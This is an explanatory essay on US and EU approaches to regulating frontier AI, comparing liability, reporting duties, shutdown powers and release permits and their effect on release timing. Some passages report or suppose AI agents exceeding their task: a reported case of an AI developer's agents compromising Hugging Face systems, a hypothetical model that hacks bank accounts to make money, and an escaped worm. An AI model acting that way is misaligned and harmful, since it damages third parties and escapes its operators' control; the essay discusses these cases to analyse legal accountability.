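# Can frontier AI be regulated without slowing its release? Liability, reporting duties and prior restraint

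## How a rule can delay the release of an AI model

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones. To release (or deploy) a model is to make it available outside the company that built it, either through an online service or by publishing its weights, the trained numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. For most of the technology's history, the developer alone chose the release date. Legislators have since written or proposed rules that affect developers in different ways. Some make developers report on their models and pay for harm, but let them choose when to release. Others would let a government refuse or withdraw permission. Whether a government can regulate frontier AI without slowing its release depends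 on which rules it chooses and how they fit with the developer's own schedule.

People who think frontier AI is dangerous disagree about whether to delay its release. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord with the White House that relies largely on auditors. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, wants developers to halt all frontier work while Congress writes legislation.

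Delaying a model's release prevents beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a month's delay keeps it from attackers, but also from a hospital that would have used it to repair its own systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned against both stifling innovation by regulating too much and moving too slowly for the pace of the technology. It set out many of the options legislators still choose from, including safety standards, reporting requirements, a supervisor with enforcement powers, and licences.

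### From paying afterwards to asking first

The legal instruments differ in how much say they give the government before a release. Damages give it the least, followed by reports, shutdown orders, injunctions and finally permits, which give it the most.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, took this form. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), its final text would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages when a breach of that duty led to such a harm. Courts judge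 what is reasonable partly by what careful firms already do, so voluntary promises can later matter in court even for companies that never made them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) raises this point about the White House accord.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, may come close to this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Whether this is strict liability or a form of negligence depends on whether developers can defend themselves by showing that they were careful.

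A safe harbor protects a developer from some liability if it meets a stated standard, for instance by passing an outside audit. Developers don't have to seek this protection, but those that want it may have to do the qualifying work before release. A liability rule that would otherwise make developers pay only after harm occurs can therefore add work before release.

A reporting duty requires a developer to publish or file information about a model, a safety plan or an incident. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), California, New York and Illinois have laws that make large developers tell the public about their safety protocols and risk assessments, and notify the state when a critical safety incident occurs. A developer may have to prepare a safety plan before releasing a model, but under a pure reporting duty no official has to approve the plan.

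A shutdown order lets the government stop a system that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A wholly new system would apparently not be covered on its first day of sale, so a shutdown power like this could interrupt a product without delaying its launch.

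An injunction is a judge's order to do or stop doing something, and it can come before or after a model's release. A plaintiff has to ask for it and persuade the judge, usually by showing, among other things, that money could not repair the harm later. The release goes ahead unless the plaintiff wins the injunction in time.

A release permit, also called licensing or pre-approval, is government approval that a developer needs before releasing a model. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would create one for advanced models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Representative Jayapal's proposal for federal AI charters would also create one, at least for high-risk systems.

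The SAFE draft would give the Commerce Secretary the power to block a release, which is similar to a permit requirement except when the agency does nothing. If the agency is short of staff or undecided, a developer facing only a blocking power may release its model, while one that needs a permit must wait. Much of the argument about "government control of releases" depends on which of these the speaker means.

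Real bills combine different kinds of rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a report of a Senate draft that would combine a duty of care with a power to block models, and would also override state AI laws. A bill's name is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect a model's release. Examining each provision's effect on the developer's schedule is more useful.

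### Four ways to move a release date

A rule can delay a model's release by setting a waiting period, requiring work before release, raising the developer's expected costs, or leaving the developer unsure what the law requires.

The closest thing to a mandatory waiting period in US policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. A statute could make such a period compulsory. Whether it delayed the launch would depend on when the period began. A developer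 that could submit a nearly finished model 30 days before its planned release could keep that date, but if the period began only once the model was otherwise ready for release, the launch would be 30 days later.

**Required work.** Suppose that a law makes a developer complete a risk assessment before release. The same arithmetic applies. Let T be the date on which the developer would have released the model without the rule, and R the earliest date on which it can meet every legal requirement, waiting included. Then

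delay = max(0, R − T).

A duty can take a great deal of staff time without causing delay, so long as the work runs alongside training and testing that the developer would have done anyway. Brookings, a Washington think tank, observes that much of California's law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. If those claims are true, R should seldom fall after T for those companies. A company that had only claimed to do the work would now have to do it. A smaller rival with no such practices would also have more to build, but only if it crosses the law's threshold.

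A liability rule can delay a release by making it cheaper for the developer to wait, even when no official sets a date and no paperwork is outstanding. In a hypothetical case, releasing a model today carries a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm, which the developer would have to pay in full, and another month of testing would halve that chance. Waiting would then save $2.5 million in expected damages. If a month of sales brings in more profit than that, the developer releases today, setting aside any concerns about reputation or conscience. If the harm were $50 billion, the same month of testing would save $250 million, which might well change the decision, provided the company could actually pay $50 billion. A company that cannot pay in full, which lawyers call judgment-proof, stands to lose less than the harm it may cause.

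The example assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that has already taken reasonable care does not reduce the damages it can expect to pay by testing further, so a clear standard of care may shorten the delay. Supporters of liability would defend this kind of delay because the rule makes the developer consider harm to other people when it chooses a release date.

**Uncertainty.** SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that this threshold leaves open, such as whether to count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or whether to count a failed run twice when it restarts from an earlier checkpoint. People disagree even about whether o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, would have fallen under the bill. The federal framework raises a similar difficulty.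 The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not made it public the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the executive order classifies the benchmarking process behind it.

A developer that is unsure what a rule requires can hold the model until it gets an answer, do work that turns out to be unnecessary, or release the model and risk breaking the rule. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always delay a release, but when it does, a clearer rule could allow an earlier one even if it imposed a heavier duty.

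### Delay, narrowing and cancellation

People who complain that a rule "held back" a model may mean that the rule delayed, narrowed or cancelled its release. A delayed release comes out later but is otherwise unchanged. A narrowed release has fewer features or is available to fewer users or in fewer countries.

Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually able to find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities, shows that a model can be released to some users and delayed for others. According to Mondaq, Anthropic released it to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and in June announced an expansion to about 200. Organisations that joined in June got the model two months after the first group, and everyone else still had no access. Researchers could therefore correctly report different delays for the same model, depending on whether they used the date of first availability or general availability.

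A developer can also narrow a release by limiting what the model will do. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of options from unrestricted release to no release, with safeguards in between, such as further training that makes a model more likely to refuse risky instructions. Users lose the uses that the model now refuses, even though the launch date is unchanged.

While a rule is blocking a model's release, it is often hard to tell whether the release has been delayed or cancelled. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would bar model releases that pose certain risks, according to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Such a bar delays a release if the developer can fix the model, but cancels it if the developer cannot, or builds a better model first. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence permanently, by contrast, would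 clearly cancel its release.

It is also hard to tell whether a rule caused a delay. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows when the model would have come out without the rule. Developers miss dates for technical and commercial reasons too, so a late launch after a new law is only weak evidence that the law caused the delay. An on-time launch is weak evidence that the law delayed nothing, unless one knows whether the developer cut features or limited who could use the model to meet the date.

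### US law in early December 2026

In early December 2026 no federal statute required a permit to release an AI model, and the binding rules written specifically for frontier developers came from the states. According to Tam's *United States*, California's reporting law had applied since January 2026, New York's was due to take effect in January 2027, Illinois had added annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut had a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. An amendment of March 2026 had brought New York's law into line with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Executive Order 14409 called its framework voluntary and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported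 in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The word "voluntary" may understate the government's control, since Hashim and colleagues wrote that the licensing regime in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. With a Republican still in the White House, the scope and timing of any federal law remained uncertain, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

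### Four positions

Defenders of liability and reporting duties argue that neither has to delay a release, because the developer still decides when to release a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus forming around publishing safety frameworks, even as the federal government has opposed state regulation out of concern that it could discourage AI development.

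One view is that every duty slows innovation, including reporting duties. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists New York's RAISE Act among the state policies it calls the "AI Terrible Ten".

People who want the government to be able to stop releases think that reports and damages come too late for the worst harms. Others object on constitutional grounds that requiring a permit for release is a prior restraint, which is a government order or permit rule that stops expression before it occurs rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints.

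A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone may favour damages and also think that permits are unconstitutional. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has published a roadmap that combines mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Defenders of reporting duties and liability disagree with critics of all duties about whether such laws have made releases later, narrower or rarer than they would have been. They disagree on two points with people who want officials to be able to veto releases: whether the threat of damages can restrain a company that could never pay for the harm, and how much anyone can do once a dangerous model has been released, since nobody can reliably recall published weights. The constitutional dispute depends on whether releasing a model is expression.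 Supporters of a veto also have to explain what would stop officials from using it on a model that is merely unwelcome.

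## The case for liability and reporting duties instead of permission

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) starts from the fact that experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. Some researchers think advanced AI is likely to threaten human existence soon. Others think such fears are overblown and that early rules would mostly block useful products. Without taking a side, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on tort law (which lets injured people sue for compensation), asks which legal tools can work while the disagreement lasts. He concludes that liability works much better than permits.

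A legislature that wants to create a permit system first has to agree on roughly how large the risk is and how much it would give up to reduce it. Officials running the system then have to decide which models are acceptable, using estimates that experts dispute. Weil thinks the resulting rules may well be too lax to help or too strict, because politics tends to amplify such disagreements rather than resolve them.

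Liability doesn't require anyone to agree on a model's risk before release. A court acts after someone has been injured, and it bases what the developer owes on that injury rather than on a forecast. The developer decides whether to release the model using its own estimate of the risk, and it may have to pay damages if that estimate is too low.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $300 million, and that the one serious danger is an accident costing $10 billion. One official puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10, so the expected harm is either $1 million or $1 billion. A permit system requires somebody to decide between these estimates, but strict liability doesn't. If the developer's own tests suggest a chance of 1 in 10,000, it expects to pay $1 million in damages and can release the model today. If they suggest 1 in 10, it expects to pay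 $1 billion and will keep working on the model, assuming it could actually pay the full $10 billion.

Weil adds that strict liability creates no compliance work that could vary by state, which answers part of the complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay from the debate over California's SB 1047, Weil predicts that developers will keep releasing models at roughly the same pace until the damages they expect to pay begin to rival the benefits. He thinks society should want them to slow down at that point. The delays would affect the models that their own developers consider dangerous.

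He has two further reasons for preferring liability. Unlike customers, bystanders can't protect themselves by switching to a safer product, so without liability a developer has little commercial reason to spend money on their safety. A permit also gives a developer little reason to do more safety work once it has been granted, whereas liability gives the developer a reason to keep looking for problems for as long as people use the model.

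The weakness of liability is that it relies heavily on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn of something like the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. The companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. In the example above, a developer that wrongly estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 releases its model as promptly as one that is right. Weil would answer that developers understand their systems far better than regulators do. That is probably true, but a company can know its product well and still be too optimistic about it. An insurer that had to assess and price the risk itself might correct some of that optimism.

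Liability can also make developers too cautious. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI development benefits many people who never pay the developer. A release might earn the developer $1 billion, bring $4 billion in benefits to people who pay nothing, and carry $2 billion in expected harm. Society would come out $3 billion ahead, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely than negligence to deter such releases. They would give tort law a supporting role, and would probably choose regulation over it if they had to pick one.

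### Why liability works better with reporting duties

People can sue only over harms they can trace. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Incident reports could help make that connection. Published safety plans give a court something to compare a developer's conduct with, and they show what other developers were doing at the time. Weil notes that insurers will also depend on model evaluations when deciding which systems to cover and how much to charge.

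Negligence law on its own can make this information scarcer. An internal memo describing a danger helps a future plaintiff prove that the company knew about it, so a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look too hard for dangers, or not to write down what it finds. In a separate law review article, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and considers this incentive especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

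A reporting duty makes it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of risks, because if the law requires a risk assessment, declining to make one is itself a violation. Some would instead encourage openness with a safe harbor, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls the "carrot".

Reporting duties don't fully solve the problem. A developer still writes its own report, and it may promise less in its safety plan if it expects a plaintiff's lawyer to quote it. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that liability needs a robust system of regulation that applies before harm occurs, with a role for government institutions or neutral outside experts, so the view that reports and damages are enough goes further than his.

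### How a claim against a developer would run

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine that a user tells a model to make money and the model then hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended this. If one of the account holders, who has never used the model, sues the developer for negligence, she has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages.

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish. American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable injury or property damage. A developer owes this duty to strangers as well as customers, even without an AI statute. Contracts can shift some of the cost between a developer and its customers. One major provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). But those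 terms don't bind the account holder, who never agreed to them.

To prove breach, she has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts look at the usual practice of careful firms, as well as statutes, expert opinion and industry standards. They tend to ask narrow questions. When a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, Weil explains, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask similarly whether a developer did the usual safety training and testing, not whether it should have built or released such a model at all. On his reading, a developer that did this usual work would probably win even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

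To prove causation, the account holder must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the theft and that the theft was a foreseeable kind of harm. If a criminal had deliberately used the model to steal from her, the developer could argue that the criminal's act broke the chain of responsibility. That argument usually fails when the developer could have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies have publicly warned of many kinds of misuse. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) adds that if autonomous agents hack into systems more often, plaintiffs may find it easier to argue that developers should have foreseen it.

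Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) analysis explains the problem the legislature was addressing: tort law relies heavily on foreseeability and blame, but AI systems can behave in ways that their developers cannot foresee. A developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability on the facts.

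Finally, the account holder has to prove her loss. Courts compensate bodily injury and property damage more readily than purely financial loss, which may be an obstacle in hacking cases. The suit may take years, and the great majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment. Settlements compensate victims but produce no ruling on what reasonable care means for a frontier developer, so companies may have to guess for some time what the law requires before they release a model.

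Two other kinds of claim would spare her some of this. One is strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider factors such as how great the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society. Weil argues that courts can and should put frontier AI development in this category. Only a few firms do it, and the risks may be unusually large.

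Courts rarely add to the list, however. They also usually decline to apply this kind of strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the model, whereas one that runs its model as an online service keeps control. Oddly, the first developer might therefore have the better defence, even though nobody can recall its model.

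The other kind of claim treats the model as a defective product. A plaintiff might say that its design was unsafe, or that the developer failed to warn of a danger. Product liability is only partly strict, despite its reputation. In many states, a plaintiff with a design claim still has to show that the maker could reasonably have designed the product differently. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts usually did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object.

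That has begun to change for chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, but only over defects in the app, not the ideas and expression in it, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman who alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images is suing its developer for design defect, manufacturing defect, failure to warn and negligence, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, probably won't protect companies from suits over what their own models produce. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) call this the generally accepted view in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*.

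For a bystander harmed by a frontier model, negligence is the most likely route today. It already covers everyone, while the other two routes require a court to expand a legal category, which judges have been slow to do. A good lawyer would plead all three, and someone harmed by a consumer chatbot has a better chance with a product claim now than in 2024.

This is a problem for Weil's argument, which works best under strict liability. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide how much care was reasonable, so the court faces the same disagreement about risk after the harm has happened. A developer that privately thinks its model is dangerous can also release it without expecting to pay much in damages if it follows standard practice. Existing law may therefore cause few delays partly because it requires too little of developers.

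Negligence law can cover harm that a release permit would miss. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company attributed the activity mainly to a research model that it used only internally, as Dickinson Wright recounts. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical, in which a model writes a computer worm during testing and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought that careless developers could plausibly be liable for it. A permit required only at release would have had no effect, because no model was being released.

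### SB 1047 and the turn to disclosure

SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to write developer liability into an AI statute, but it went well beyond liability. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down fully, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, also lists risk assessments, annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Developers would not have needed official approval to release a model, but the state could have sued them before anyone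 was hurt.

Earlier versions of the bill gave officials even more power. By June 2024, it provided for a Frontier Model Division that could, starting in 2027, change the definition of a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Anthropic offered in a letter to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and asked for a "deterrence model" in place of "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement". Developers would have chosen their own safety measures. A developer would have shared liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone downstream had partly caused it. This would have given developers a financial reason to write good protocols.

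The legislature went part of the way by dropping the planned Frontier Model Division and narrowing enforcement before harm, though it gave some of the division's powers to another state agency, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Under the amendments, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only after harm or when a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) noted that the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm had occurred, which the company called "a vector for overreach". In principle, a judge could have delayed a model's release because its developer had neglected a duty in the bill.

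Weil, responding to the first letter, shared Anthropic's preference for deterrence but thought its version far too weak. Anthropic had described AI safety as a young field whose best practices were still being researched. Weil argued that a developer could therefore follow every best practice, still cause a disaster, and owe nothing under Anthropic's proposal. He wanted strict liability. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages after near misses, because a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay for the harm.

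The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, 2024 and the Senate on August 29, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He also argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

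Newsom then convened a group of academics and other experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed that approach in SB 53, the 2025 reporting law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". SB 53 imposed reporting duties but created no new liability to people harmed by a model, so victims still had to rely on ordinary tort law.

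In October 2026, Anthropic went beyond deterrence and circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model's release or use if there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A judge would have to approve the block, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. This power is narrower than an injunction to enforce every duty in SB 1047, but it would still let the government stop a release before any harm occurs, which Anthropic wanted to avoid in 2024.

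### New liability proposals in Congress

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would clarify developers' liability for harm that their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Weil thinks liability matters most for third parties. Such a law's effect on release dates would depend largely on whether they still had to prove that the developer was careless. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

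Trahan has also worked on reporting duties. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a broad AI draft in June 2026. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which would make frontier developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was waiting for a committee hearing. If Congress passed both bills, federal law would combine reporting duties with easier lawsuits, much as this view recommends.

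Republicans have also sponsored liability bills. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by Hawley's office. This would settle a question that courts are working through case by case. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. Plaintiffs would not have to show that a better design existed if the one at issue was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

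Hawley's newer bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals with hacking. The existing federal computer-fraud statute requires proof of intent, and Minnesota Lawyer reported in August 2026, citing several law firms, that no court had decided how to determine intent when an AI program rather than a person causes the intrusion. The bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to set reasonable safeguards. State and federal attorneys general could also sue to block developers and operators that commit or attempt hacking offences, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Like SB 1047, the bill is described as a liability measure but also contains a power to stop conduct.

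Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make a developer liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort for a human, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, courts would presume that the system had the mental state they would infer in a person who behaved the same way, and the developer could try to rebut this. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects, in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, that the presumption would make it significantly easier for plaintiffs to win. Weil answers that, without such a rule, an innocent victim may have nobody to sue.

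### The EU's revised product liability law

The European Union has already made the change that these American bills propose. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive doesn't require official approval before a product is sold.

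The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These rules help only after an injury, so they don't replace public reporting, but they reduce what a company gains by keeping quiet.

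A manufacturer remains liable for defects it introduces through later software updates. It can generally defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of frontier models may well try to use that defence, because even experts struggle to predict how these models behave.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used only for work, so a company would need another legal basis to sue if an AI agent broke into its systems. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped both businesses and individuals prove that a developer was at fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which left businesses with each member state's ordinary fault rules.

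## The objection that any duty slows innovation

Many critics of AI regulation think a law can hold back innovation even if it leaves the release date to the developer. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, made this argument about technology in general in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless those who want to restrict them can show that serious harm is likely. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm funds many AI startups, wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the biggest threat to young technology companies.

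Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a more detailed version of the argument. Ball accepts some rules and thinks a free society has a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. But he expects that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, hospitals, schools and media companies could press it to slow down products that compete with them. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse of frontier models. When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which was sponsoring a California bill similar to his proposal. He later advised the White House on AI policy and now works at OpenAI.

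### How a cost works like a tax

A duty can reduce innovation without forbidding anything. Suppose a company has ideas for ten models and expects the first to earn a profit of $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. If the law adds $2.5 million in reporting and legal costs to each release, the company will drop the two least profitable models, just as it would under a tax of that amount on each release. People outside the company won't notice the loss, because the models were never released. Critics can therefore argue that a law has done damage even if every well-known model comes out on time.

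How much a duty slows innovation depends on its cost relative to the value of the release. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model is unlikely to abandon it over a $2.5 million report, but it might abandon a minor update. Ball notes that developers already change their models' weights almost weekly, so a duty on every new version would be far more expensive than one on the company as a whole. He prefers to regulate the company, partly because models change so quickly.

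Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen measured this kind of effect in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021). In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must follow many additional labour rules, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff. The economists used patents to measure innovation and compared firms on either side of the threshold. Larger firms are usually more likely to innovate, but the share of innovating firms fell sharply just below 50 employees, which suggests that some firms were avoiding growing past the threshold.

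They then looked at what happened when demand in a firm's export markets rose for reasons outside its control. Firms generally responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The economists fitted a model to the data and estimated that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. Only incremental innovation fell, and firms that did innovate tended to attempt more radical inventions.

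These figures don't transfer easily to laws that bind only the largest AI developers. Illinois's SB 315, for example, applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). France has many firms with about 50 employees, but very few frontier developers earn about $500 million.

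The few developers near the threshold also have less reason to stay small than a French firm with 49 employees, which might stop hiring to stay below 50. Suppose that crossing the threshold costs a developer $5 million a year and that it keeps half of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. Another $10 million in annual revenue would cover the cost, and a company with $499 million in revenue, growing by 50% a year, would add that much in about two weeks. It would be unlikely to turn customers away to avoid the rules.

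The comparison also fails for companies well above the threshold. In the French model, these companies keep paying the implicit tax and innovate less because of it. A frontier developer would also keep paying for its reports, but a $10 million reporting programme is only 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion. Its burden would be much lighter than the French one unless the law also exposed it to large damages. The study is good evidence that duties can reduce innovation without banning anything, but weak evidence that a reporting law for large developers reduces it by much. It measured patents, so it provides no direct evidence about release dates. A later section covers the measured effects of reporting laws.

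### Small firms, vague standards and differing state laws

Many compliance costs are roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. A $5 million compliance programme costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. Legislators can address this by exempting small companies, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold. Ball warns that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover more companies over time, because today's frontier model will soon be ordinary. A revenue threshold mostly avoids this problem.

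But exemptions from reporting don't protect small developers from lawsuits. Ordinary negligence law has no revenue threshold, and a startup is less able than a large company to afford a legal defense. Concern for small firms is therefore a stronger objection to liability than to reporting laws, though the people who raise it often attack reporting laws.

Critics also complain that vague standards make companies' lawyers too cautious. When California legislators first considered SB 813, a 2025 bill on certifying AI models, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill did not define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". Ball similarly argues that laws requiring businesses to assess the risks of using AI add paperwork without specifying what responsible use looks like. He would prefer objective, quantitative standards.

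Precise rules have their own problems. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported a later version of SB 813, argued that technical requirements written into a statute may become obsolete before they take effect. BSA, a software trade group, worried that the bill would favour particular testing methods too early. A legislature can't fully satisfy both people who want clear instructions and people who think it is too soon to give any. Repealing AI statutes wouldn't remove the vagueness, because the "reasonable care" that tort law already requires is as vague as anything in them. New duties can still add uncertainty until regulators explain them or courts interpret them.

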